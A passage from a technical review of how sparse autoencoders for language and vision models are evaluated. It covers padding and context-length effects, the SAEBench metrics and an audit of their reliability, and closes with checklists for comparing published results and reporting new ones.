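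Earlier results from Gao and colleagues suggest that even SAEs that work on long texts usually do better on short ones. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens. For attention outputs, it was almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. In the residual stream, it kept rising more gradually before levelling off. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear pattern, but it also seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens.

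Padding can distort the same scores, though it was not the cause here. If 30% of the counted tokens are padding and the SAE does not raise the loss on the padding, a true delta loss of 0.5 appears as 0.35. Padding can also inflate loss recovered. Suppose the loss on real tokens is 3.3 normally, 3.8 with the SAE and 12 with zero ablation, so the SAE recovers 94.3%. If the model predicts padding perfectly with or without the SAE but has a loss of 12 on it under zero ablation, including the same 30% of padding raises the score to 96.4%.

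Padding can also distort variance explained. The earlier SAE had a squared error of 400 on activations with a variance of 4,000, so it explained 90% of the variance. If half of the tokens are padding, all with the same activation at a squared distance of 4,000 from the mean of the real tokens, the total variance falls to 3,000. If the SAE reconstructs the padding perfectly, its average error falls to 200 and variance explained rises to 93.3%.

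### Informal publication and open code

These choices went unstated partly because the work was published informally. Bloom called the post "fairly informal", and its text left out the context length and the formulas for both the training error and variance explained. Readers had to find these in the code or ask. Anthropic likewise asked readers to treat its April 2024 notes like preliminary remarks from a colleague at a lab meeting, although *Scaling Monosemanticity* relies on those notes for its training details.

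Informal notes can also contain errors that others copy. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, another Anthropic note (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues), described its training setup as a starting point for outside groups. The first version gave the range of the initial weights as $\pm 1/n$ instead of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the input. Anyone who followed it with an input width of 2,304 would have started with weights 48 times too small. Anthropic corrected the page and noted the change.

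But a more formal paper would not necessarily have prevented the confusion over the GPT-2 SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues wrote a conventional paper with a training appendix that gives no context length either. Bloom's public weights and code were more useful to a sceptical reader, because they let Marks run the SAEs independently and Riggs test how they performed at different positions. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, however carefully the company describes them.

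Because the code was open, someone had already pointed out another mistake within a day of the release. Bloom had used ghost gradients, an extra term in the training loss meant to revive inactive latents. In that term, the code applied a ReLU before an exponential. The ReLU turned an inactive latent's negative input into zero, so the exponential always gave 1 and the encoder received no signal that could revive the latent. After further experiments, Bloom reported that the SAEs were still quite good, but that a correct version left fewer latents inactive.

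Public code is still a poor substitute for a written description. The researchers ruled out several wrong explanations before they compared context lengths, and most readers of a results table will never open the code behind it. Marks was unsure which loss figure authors should publish, since the SAEs did well on the task they were trained on. Marks suggested reporting the loss both at the training length and on texts of arbitrary length. Neuronpedia's configuration page for the first of Bloom's SAEs, *0-RES-JB*, now lists a context size of 128.

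## What shared libraries and benchmark suites standardized

Bloom and Marks measured the same SAEs with separate code, so they had to compare their choices one by one to find the differences. Researchers who use a shared library start from the same scaling rule, error formula and choice of tokens, and a configuration file records what they change. But shared code can also spread a questionable formula to all its users, as happened with variance explained.

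### Conventions in the training libraries

Bloom's code grew into SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading SAEs. The main example in its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, uses an L1 coefficient of 5, Anthropic's default from April 2024. It also sets `normalize_activations` to `expected_average_only_in`, which the developers recommend for matching Anthropic's setup. The coefficient has its intended strength only when activations are scaled to a mean norm of $\sqrt{n}$, as Anthropic's are.

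A shorter example in the same guide keeps the coefficient but leaves out the normalization option, so anyone who copies it gets the library's default. If that default is no normalization, and the activations have 768 entries and a mean norm of 100, a coefficient of 5 would be about 3.6 times weaker than Anthropic intended.

Marks co-wrote another library, dictionary_learning, which Karvonen and colleagues used to train the SAEs for SAEBench. They multiplied the activations by a single constant so that their mean squared norm was 1, the same rule as in *Gemma Scope*. After training, they folded the constant into the weights.

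Sparsity coefficients therefore don't transfer between the two setups, although both use dataset-wide scaling. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so its activations are about 48 times smaller under the SAEBench rule than under Anthropic's. With a summed squared error and an L1 penalty, a coefficient of 5 on Anthropic's scale corresponds to about 0.10 on the SAEBench scale. If the penalty counts active latents instead, the same coefficient corresponds to about 0.002.

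SAELens removes some other sources of confusion. It saves BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, with the fixed threshold built in. SAEs trained with the library and shared on Hugging Face come with a file that lists their training settings, including context length. Marks could have found the 128-token limit much sooner with a file like this.

Users also choose how to prepare the text. The guide lists pre-tokenized datasets with context lengths from 128 to 8,192 tokens, and its preparation example has separate settings for the opening marker and the marker between documents. These choices affect how often high-norm tokens occur, so two researchers with identical SAE settings can train on quite different activations.

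### One codebase and more than 200 SAEs

SAEBench combines a set of trained SAEs with code for scoring them. Karvonen and colleagues published the final version at ICML in 2025, with eight metrics and more than 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-annealing. P-annealing SAEs start training with an L1 penalty, which gradually changes into something closer to a count of active latents.

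Karvonen and colleagues trained each type of SAE with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They did this at one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma 2 2B, for a total of 252 combinations. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens of the Pile in the same order, in contexts of 1,024 tokens. The SAEs with a sparsity penalty could miss their L0 targets.

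The eight metrics are:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| L0 and loss recovered | Sparsity, and the effect of splicing on the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to classify text |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general concept stays silent because a more specific latent has taken over its role |
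| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity and leave others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class affects that class alone |

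Since the paper was published, SAE Bench's developers have added a second version of sparse probing with far more datasets. The project's software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore lists nine evaluations, though it still gives the total as eight. The developers also maintain a separate branch, with every dependency fixed to a specific version, for reproducing the paper's results.

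### How SAEBench handles scale, text and error

The suite accepts any SAE that has an `encode` function, which turns activations into latents, and a `decode` function, which turns latents back into activations. Users can also load SAEs from SAELens and dictionary_learning. The SAE receives raw activations, so if the scaling has not been folded into its weights, the user can apply it inside `encode` and reverse it inside `decode`.

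Per-token normalization fits this arrangement less well because `decode` receives only the latents. The SAE object has to store each token's mean and norm when encoding and retrieve them when decoding.

For the core metrics, Karvonen and colleagues use OpenWebText, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. They measure loss recovered on 3,200 sequences, or about 410,000 tokens, and sparsity on 32,000 sequences. In all evaluations they mask beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens, because some SAEs, including those in *Gemma Scope*, were never trained on them. In some models, masking also removes most of the tokens that cause one direction to dominate the variance, but not in models with massive activations on ordinary words.

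A test limited to 128 tokens can't detect poor reconstruction at later positions. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations well up to position 128 and badly after it, so they would pass. The SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues probably don't have this problem because they were trained on 1,024-token contexts, though they may still score slightly better on short texts than on long ones.

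Loss recovered uses zero ablation as its baseline. In their online introduction to the suite, Karvonen and colleagues give the metric's range as 0 to 1, but some SAEs on Gemma-7B scored outside it.

Variance explained is less standardized. The paper gives a formula for loss recovered but none for variance explained, and the online introduction describes it only as the share of variability in the data that the SAE captures. Early code in both SAEBench and SAELens averaged per-token ratios instead of taking the ratio of averages. Users noticed when SAEBench scores didn't match their own calculations. The two versions gave roughly proportional scores for SAEs at the same site, so rankings there changed little, but the proportion differed between layers. Scores labelled "variance explained" may therefore depend on the software version as well as the SAE.

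Even with shared code, users still control several choices that affect the scores:

| Choice | SAEBench default | What users still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input scale | The SAE receives raw activations | How to scale activations during training |
| Evaluation text | OpenWebText in 128-token sequences | Whether to edit the defaults |
| Tokens | No opening markers, closing markers or padding | Which tokens the SAE trains on |
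| Loss baseline | Zero ablation | The model and site, which determine how much damage zero ablation does |
| Variance explained | The formula in the installed version | Which version to install |
| Comparison SAEs | Seven types, three widths, six target L0 values | How long to train a new SAE and how carefully to tune it |

Batch size can also affect the results of evaluations that train a small classifier or a mask, so SAE Bench's developers advise using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison.

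### When a better curve does not mean better latents

SAEBench showed that SAEs with better L0 and reconstruction do not reliably score better on the other metrics. In the 65,000-latent SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in loss recovered between architectures at L0 values below 100. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Most of these differences nearly disappeared at L0 values between 100 and 500.

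Matryoshka SAEs came fifth in that ranking but did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Their lead was clearest at L0 values between 40 and 200. Among the smaller reversals, Gated SAEs scored better than p-annealing SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

Absorption can improve an SAE's sparsity-fidelity curve while making its latents worse. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", which adds 2 to L0, the number of active latents. If the "short" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the token equally well with that latent alone. L0 then falls with no change in error, but the "starts with S" latent is no longer active on "short", even though the word starts with S. Training for sparsity therefore encourages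 absorption.

Increasing SAE size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every type of SAE. Absorption got worse for all types, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that larger ordinary SAEs split concepts into narrower pieces, while the nested dictionaries in Matryoshka SAEs preserve the broad ones.

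This is good evidence that the curve is incomplete, but weaker evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better in general. Their advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests to work well. The study also covers only one layer of each model, and above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no longer the best type.

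The suite's results also depend heavily on how the SAEs are trained. In the test version from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other types. For the final version, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the training method from *Towards Monosemanticity* with Anthropic's April 2024 method, and ReLU SAEs then had the most absorption. They believe the earlier SAEs looked good because many of their latents never activated. Both versions used the label "ReLU SAE", so a shared benchmark doesn't remove the need for a complete description of training.

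As another check, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs on the real model scored significantly higher on most metrics, but not on TPP. They caution that most of the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. For instance, TPP measures changes in a classifier's accuracy, and the classifiers on the random model were much less accurate to begin with.

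### A later paper that follows the protocol

In May 2026, Brzozowski and Chung followed the SAEBench protocol to test their aligned training method, which forces the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column to equal 1. This constraint is meant to keep the direction that activates a latent in line with the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. They used the same two models, layers, dictionary sizes and text collections as SAEBench. At matched L0, aligned ReLU SAEs had higher variance explained and loss recovered than ordinary ReLU SAEs.

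Brzozowski and Chung's main runs used 50 million training tokens, a tenth of the SAEBench amount. The aligned and ordinary SAEs had the same training budget, so they can be compared with each other, but readers shouldn't place these results on the SAEBench curves. They also trained SAEs on 500 million tokens and compared them with the released SAEBench SAEs, and aligned training still did better on the reconstruction metrics. They compute variance explained as a ratio of averages, so their values for it may not match those from early versions of the SAEBench code.

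The evidence that aligned training produces more useful latents is less clear. Brzozowski and Chung tested this with SCR. Aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B ordinary SAEs had a slight advantage up to an L0 of about 110. The choice of SCR is also a problem, because an audit published the same month recommends against using it.

### How reliable the scores are

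The audit, by SAEBench co-author Chanin, covers six evaluations in detail: SCR, TPP, automated interpretability, RAVEL and both versions of sparse probing. It tests how much scores change when an evaluation is repeated, whether they distinguish between SAEs, and whether they match the ground truth when it is known.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

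$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

A smaller difference between two SAEs could easily be noise.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sparse probing, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
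| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The new version of sparse probing is much steadier, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. Sarawatula and Klindt's gain of 0.055 from whitening TopK SAEs exceeds the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference, even between a single pair of SAEs.

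Chanin then tested whether the metrics could distinguish between SAEs. One set contained four clearly different SAEs: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. Chanin scored them repeatedly over 1.5 billion training tokens and divided the spread between SAEs by the random variation between checkpoints of the same SAE. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than this variation.

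The other, much harder set contained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE, all with $k = 100$, that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each kind from three random seeds and calculated what share of the variation in each score came from the kind of SAE. In simulations, a share above 0.20 arose by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

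| Metric | Signal-to-noise ratio, different SAEs | Share of variation due to the SAE, similar SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 | 0.39 |
| Variance explained | 14.2 | 0.39 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 | 0.16 |
| New sparse probing, one latent | 5.4–6.6 | 0.27 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 | 0.05 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 | 0.25 |
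| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 3.5–3.9 | 0.09 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 1.1–1.6 | 0.10 |

(The ranges cover several settings of the same metric.)

The ratio of 14.2 makes reconstruction error look better than it would in most comparisons, because two of the four SAEs had twice as many active latents as the others, which lowers the error almost automatically. A comparison at equal L0 would be harder, as the second set shows. In that set, mean squared error still ranked the four kinds in the same order for all three seeds. The share of 0.39 for mean squared error is probably an underestimate, because the rest of the variation includes real improvement during training.

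KL divergence and cross-entropy loss did well on the different SAEs but fell below the 0.20 cutoff on the similar ones. Measures of an SAE's effect on the model's predictions may therefore be too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs without several training runs. The four core reconstruction metrics that passed the cutoff were mean squared error, variance explained, cosine similarity and the share of latents that ever activate, though the last does not measure reconstruction.

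A metric can also give consistent results without measuring what a researcher wants to know. In all three seeds, the SAE that sampled one nested size had the lowest reconstruction error, while the one that sampled two did best on the new sparse probing test with five latents. Across the metrics with usable signal, the average rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship) was 0.44 for the four different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

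### Why the audit rejects SCR and TPP

To test against known truth, Chanin used the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, which have 16,384 known directions. The test covered 35 SAEs of five types, each with 4,096 latents. One measure of their true quality was how closely their decoder columns matched the known directions.

Sparse probing generally ranked the SAEs in the right order. With combinations of directions that the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with true quality rose from 0.48 with one latent to 0.87 with 16. TPP's correlation was −0.03 with 10 latents deleted, the setting that Chanin treats as standard. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at that setting but fell to −0.64 with 500 latents, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

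Both scores could also fall as training continued. TPP with 50 or more latents deleted declined for all four of the clearly different SAEs. SCR with 10 latents declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens, although their reconstruction kept improving.

The case against TPP is strong, because it is noisy and nearly unrelated to true quality at its standard setting. The case against SCR is also strong when it deletes many latents. It is more debatable when SCR deletes 10, since the correlation with true quality is then 0.65, close to sparse probing's with a single latent (0.48 to 0.70, depending on the task). However, SCR's correlation at 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variants of the artificial data. Each variant involved only five trained SAEs, so the individual figures are rough, but a score whose correlation with quality may change sign between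 similar datasets is a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they did best. They keep their advantage on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. Chanin did not audit absorption, because that metric measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

The audit also gives a good reason to keep reporting reconstruction error. Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Reconstruction error would have revealed the damage, but both versions of sparse probing and automated interpretability gave nearly identical scores before and after, because they use only the encoder. For example, the original sparse probing test scored 0.858 before shuffling and 0.857 after.

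Shared code made results easier to reproduce. When Chanin compared new scores for another Gemma Scope SAE with the SAEBench team's published scores, all agreed to within 0.012 except SCR with 500 latents, which differed by 0.042. The comparison did not include reconstruction metrics, and Chanin knows the suite well, but the agreement was still far closer than Bloom and Marks had at first. A newer version of a library that SAEBench depends on had broken the RAVEL evaluation, and Chanin had to patch it.

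### A common protocol for vision models

Researchers who train SAEs on image models had no standard protocol of this kind. Gohil, Sheng and Feng introduced *ViSAEBench* (2026) to provide one. They trained 60 SAEs on five vision transformers that were the same size and processed the same ImageNet images, but were pretrained in four ways. The suite has seven metrics, including a new one for whether a latent is active on a coherent region of an image.

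The choice of image model explained more than 90% of the variance on three metrics and more than 60% on five. Reconstruction error was the only metric on which SAE settings mattered most. Gohil and colleagues conclude that a study with a single image model often measures properties of that model more than of the SAE. In the most extreme case, SAEs on a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images showed no spatial structure beyond chance, whatever their settings, while SAEs on the other four models showed a lot.

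Gohil and colleagues also found a rank correlation of −0.70 between reconstruction error and downstream task performance across image models. They describe this as a divergence and advise against comparing vision SAEs by reconstruction error alone. Their description fits only if a higher score is better on both measures, which would mean that SAEs with better reconstruction tended to preserve the task less well. If the first measure is plain error, where lower is better, −0.70 would mean that the two measures largely agree.

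## How to compare two published results and report your own

The safest way to compare two SAEs is to run both through the same evaluation code, such as SAEBench. Readers who have only the two papers can often convert the published figures to a common form, or at least determine that the figures can't be converted.

### Seven checks, in order

The early checks come first because they can make the later ones pointless. For example, if two results come from different layers, no formula can convert the error at one layer into the error at the other.

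1. Match the model, site and layer. "Layer 8" can mean the residual stream before or after block 8, so compare the hook names, the labels that software gives to exact sites. Also check how the authors loaded the model. TransformerLens, a library for reading activations, can rewrite a model's weights so that the entries of each residual stream vector average zero. In a model with LayerNorm this leaves the predictions unchanged, but the SAE receives different vectors. SAELens advises that it is often best to turn this option off.
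2. Recover the input scale, which may appear only in a footnote or a configuration file. Look especially for per-token normalization, because it rules out several conversions.
3. Identify the denominator of the error, and whether the authors measured the error before or after undoing any normalization.
4. Identify the ablation baseline and find the model's original loss.
5. Check the evaluation text, context length and excluded tokens.
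6. Match L0, or find SAEs from the same series on either side of the target.
7. Only then compare the scores, using the unexplained or unrecovered shares.

The same checks apply to delta loss as to the percentages. In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one reader called a rise of 0.3 in loss substantial because it is roughly the gap between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B on the Pile. Another replied that this was probably about right, but that the two numbers are not directly comparable because the post's losses came from OpenWebText and a model with a different tokenizer.

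### Which figures convert

| Published figure | Wanted figure | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error summed over entries | Squared error averaged over entries | Exact: divide by the number of entries |
| Error after scaling by one known constant | Raw error | Exact: divide by the constant squared |
| Summed error at a mean squared norm of 1 | Uncentered ratio | Exact: the same number |
| Raw summed error | Uncentered ratio | Needs the mean squared norm |
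| Uncentered ratio | FVU | Needs the squared norm of the mean, as a share of the mean squared norm |
| Total FVU | FVU outside the first principal component | Needs that component's share of the variance; approximate |
| Spliced loss | Delta loss | Needs the original loss |
| Delta loss | Loss recovered | Needs the ablated loss and the original loss |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation | Needs both ablated losses and the original loss |
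| FVU after per-token normalization | FVU in the original space | Run the SAE again |
| Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Run the SAE again |
| Delta loss | KL divergence | Run the SAE again |
| FVU | Delta loss | Run the SAE again |
| Any score | The same score on other tokens or longer texts | Run the SAE again |

A reader with access to the model can measure any unpublished statistic in the middle rows. Measuring those in the last five rows also requires the SAE's weights.

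If one SAE has two scores, a reader can also use them to convert scores for other SAEs at the same site. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) lists two scores for each of eight GPT-2 Small SAEs, and the scores behave like loss recovered under zero ablation and under mean ablation. The smallest SAE, with 768 latents, has 91.5% and 87.6%, and the largest, with 98,304, has 98.0% and 97.0%. Subtracting each score from 100% leaves 8.5% and 12.4% for the smallest SAE and 2.0% and 3.0% for the largest. Across all eight SAEs, the second remainder is between 1.4 and 1.5 times the first. The conversion formula predicts a nearly constant ratio, so a reader could apply this ratio to any other SAE tested on the same site and text.

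### Why L0 has to match

*Normalizing sparse autoencoders*, a forum post, proposed an SAE design that better handles activations of different sizes. In the comments, the author called the new and ordinary SAEs reasonably close in sparsity because their L0 values were within a factor of two. A reader replied that, in their experience, a factor of two makes "a pretty huge difference" to reconstruction, and asked for whole curves or two SAEs with almost exactly the same L0. The author pointed to a pair at layer 5 with almost identical L0, which showed no observable difference.

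Anthropic's April 2024 table covers SAEs trained with three L1 coefficients at three sites. If the error follows a power law between neighbouring points in that table, halving L0 raises the normalized error by 26% to 106%. The effect can be smaller on other models. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a rise of only 12% when $k$ falls from 64 to 32 in an SAE with 131,072 latents, but this is still larger than many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

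In the case mentioned earlier from the same notes, L0 fell by 30% while the error changed by less than 1%. On the curves in the table, a fall of that size would raise the error by between 13% and 45%. The case does not contradict those curves, because the two runs differed in training length and number of latents and so were not on the same curve. Anthropic concluded that comparisons of L0 and error require care because L0 can be unstable.

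Comparing the errors of two methods is unfair when their L0 values differ greatly. If the errors are equal, a moderately lower L0 may only mean that fewer latents have tiny nonzero activations. Reporting L0 and error at several points for each method, with the L1 total or a count of latents whose activations exceed a stated size, would show whether the gain is real. Training loss can't show this because, as Anthropic notes, losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable.

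Authors who have several SAEs per method can match L0 by interpolation. Gao and colleagues did this for designs that can't set L0 exactly, drawing straight lines between points on logarithmic axes. If a method has an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 40 and 0.12 at 80, its interpolated FVU at 60 is

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{60}{40}\right)^{\ln(0.12/0.20)/\ln(80/40)} \approx 0.148$$

Someone with only one SAE per method can trim the denser one by keeping its $k$ largest latent values on each token. This doesn't necessarily put the trimmed SAE at a disadvantage, since Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a light penalty and trimming it afterwards is sometimes more efficient than training with a heavier penalty. One commenter on Bloom's release also reported that, on one task, an SAE with an L0 of 50, cut to its top 10 latents, did better than an SAE with an L0 of 10.

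Trimming works only for reducing the number of latents. When Gao and colleagues let a TopK SAE use more latents than in training, the error fell slightly at first and then rose substantially.

### OpenAI's and Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small

OpenAI and Bloom both released SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, so the two releases look easy to compare.

| | OpenAI, layer 8 | Bloom, SAE 9 |
|---|---|---|
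| Site | After block 8 | Before block 9 |
| Latents | 32,768 or 131,072 | 24,576 |
| Input | Each token centered on its own entries and scaled to length 1 | No scaling described |
| Context length | 64 | 128 |
| L0 | Fixed at $k$ | 71.1 on average |
| Reconstruction | Normalized MSE, in plots | 92.05% variance explained |
| Effect on predictions | Delta loss and KL divergence, in plots | Spliced loss of 3.45, original about 3.3 |

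OpenAI's layer 8 and Bloom's SAE 9 use the same vectors, despite their different numbers. Neuronpedia's configuration page for an OpenAI SAE gives a hook name ending in `resid_post`, meaning after the block, while the page for one of Bloom's gives `resid_pre`, meaning before it. Both count blocks from zero. The residual stream after block 8 is the stream before block 9, so matching 8 with 8 would be one block off.

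The reconstruction scores cannot be converted into each other, because OpenAI normalized each token before measuring the error, which greatly reduces the weight of GPT-2's first tokens. Bloom's score may also be uncentered, since Bloom rechecked the formula only at the layers Marks had tested, which did not include this one.

Delta loss looks more promising because neither release uses an ablation baseline in its main results. Bloom's delta loss is about 0.15, but the post rounds the original loss to 3.3. The unrounded loss could be between 3.25 and 3.35, so the delta loss could be between about 0.10 and 0.20. The texts also differ in length.

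The two SAEs' L0 values probably differ by more than a factor of two. Gao and colleagues describe using a GPT-2 SAE with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$. If the released SAE at this layer has the same $k$, Bloom's has 2.2 times as many active latents.

Gao and colleagues trained their own ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found that TopK reconstructed better at equal L0 and an equal number of latents. That is good evidence about the two designs but not about Bloom's SAE, because their ReLU SAEs trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens, about 170 times as many tokens as Bloom's 300 million. Nobody can tell from the published numbers which of the two released SAEs reconstructs GPT-2's activations better at equal sparsity.

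### A shared test of both releases

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) compares SAEs on a common test of whether changing their latents can change the country that GPT-2 small assigns to a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. The test uses 40 cities with single-token names. For each SAE, Chaudhary and Geiger learned which latents to swap between two cities, then averaged the accuracy on the fact that should change and the fact that should stay the same.

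They compared the SAEs with GPT-2's own neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the best directions for the task from labelled examples. They also spliced in each reconstruction without any swaps and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The ranges cover the country and continent versions.

| Features | Swapping score, layer 1 | Swapping score, layer 5 | Correct after splicing, layer 1 | Correct after splicing, layer 5 |
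|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71–72% | 72–73% | 100% | 100% |
| DAS | 94–96% | 94–96% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73% | 70% | 95% | 88–90% |
| Bloom's SAE | 43–45% | 62–64% | 47–56% | 77–86% |

OpenAI's SAEs did better than Bloom's here but only about as well as the neurons. Each city appeared after about 50 words and punctuation marks, which is probably within the sequence lengths used to train both releases. However, the SAEs were not matched on L0, which can't be read from the paper's sparsity figures. In those figures, 2% of Bloom's latents, or about 490, are active at layer 1, while the published L0 near that depth is below 20. The 2% probably counts latents that were active on at least one prompt.

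Judging by the errors at later layers, Bloom's SAEs probably received activations unlike those they trained on, which is a more serious problem. After block 10, the squared error was about 533,000 for Bloom's SAE and 3,300 for OpenAI's. Unless OpenAI's SAE explained more than 99% of the mean squared norm, Bloom's did worse than an SAE that always outputs zeros. Yet Bloom reported that the SAEs around that depth explained 91% to 93% of the variance.

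One possible cause is that Chaudhary and Geiger matched the SAEs by layer number. They took activations after each block and report a result for Bloom's SAE after the last block, 11. Bloom's table lists no SAE for that site, although *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* shows 13 runs, so a thirteenth SAE may exist. Another possible cause is the weight-rewriting option in TransformerLens. If Bloom trained with it on and Chaudhary and Geiger tested with it off, each test activation would have contained an extra component. OpenAI's normalization removes that component, so OpenAI's SAEs would have been unaffected.

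Until someone rules these causes out, the study is better evidence of how OpenAI's SAEs compare with neurons than of how they compare with Bloom's SAEs. A new comparison would take little work, because SAELens can load Bloom's weights and *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* provides OpenAI's in a form it can also load. A fair test would pair the sites correctly, check the loading options, trim Bloom's SAE to OpenAI's $k$, and measure delta loss as well as the error in both spaces. It should use texts of 64 tokens, because SAEBench's default of 128 would test OpenAI's SAEs at positions they weren't trained on, where GPT-2 SAEs can fail badly.

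### What to report

Each item in this list prevents a particular mistake:

- Give the exact hook name and the options used to load the model, so that nobody tests the SAE one block away or on altered activations.
- Give the scaling rule, the constant and whether the released weights already include it. Otherwise users may scale twice or not at all.
- Print the error formula, and publish the mean squared norm and the squared norm of the mean. Readers can then tell a better SAE from a more generous denominator.
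- Publish the original, spliced, zero-ablated and mean-ablated losses to at least three decimal places. This prevents a destructive baseline from hiding damage, and prevents rounding from swallowing a small delta loss.
- Name the evaluation text, context length and excluded tokens, because an SAE that works on short texts may fail on long ones.
- Report L0 as measured on the evaluation tokens, for several SAEs per method, so that readers don't mistake a move along the curve for an improvement.
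- State the number of latents and training tokens, so that a method doesn't get credit for a larger budget.
- Repeat training with several random seeds, so that a lucky run doesn't pass for a better method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports averages and standard deviations over five seeds and sets its L0 targets in a separate pilot run with another seed.

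Before publishing any loss, authors should splice the true activations back into the model through the same code that handles the reconstructions. The result must equal the original loss, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code is changing the activations or putting them in the wrong place, and every spliced loss it produces is suspect. As a second check, authors should replace the SAE with a function that returns zeros, which must give the zero-ablated loss. They should also plot delta loss against position, because neither check can detect an SAE that fails on long texts.
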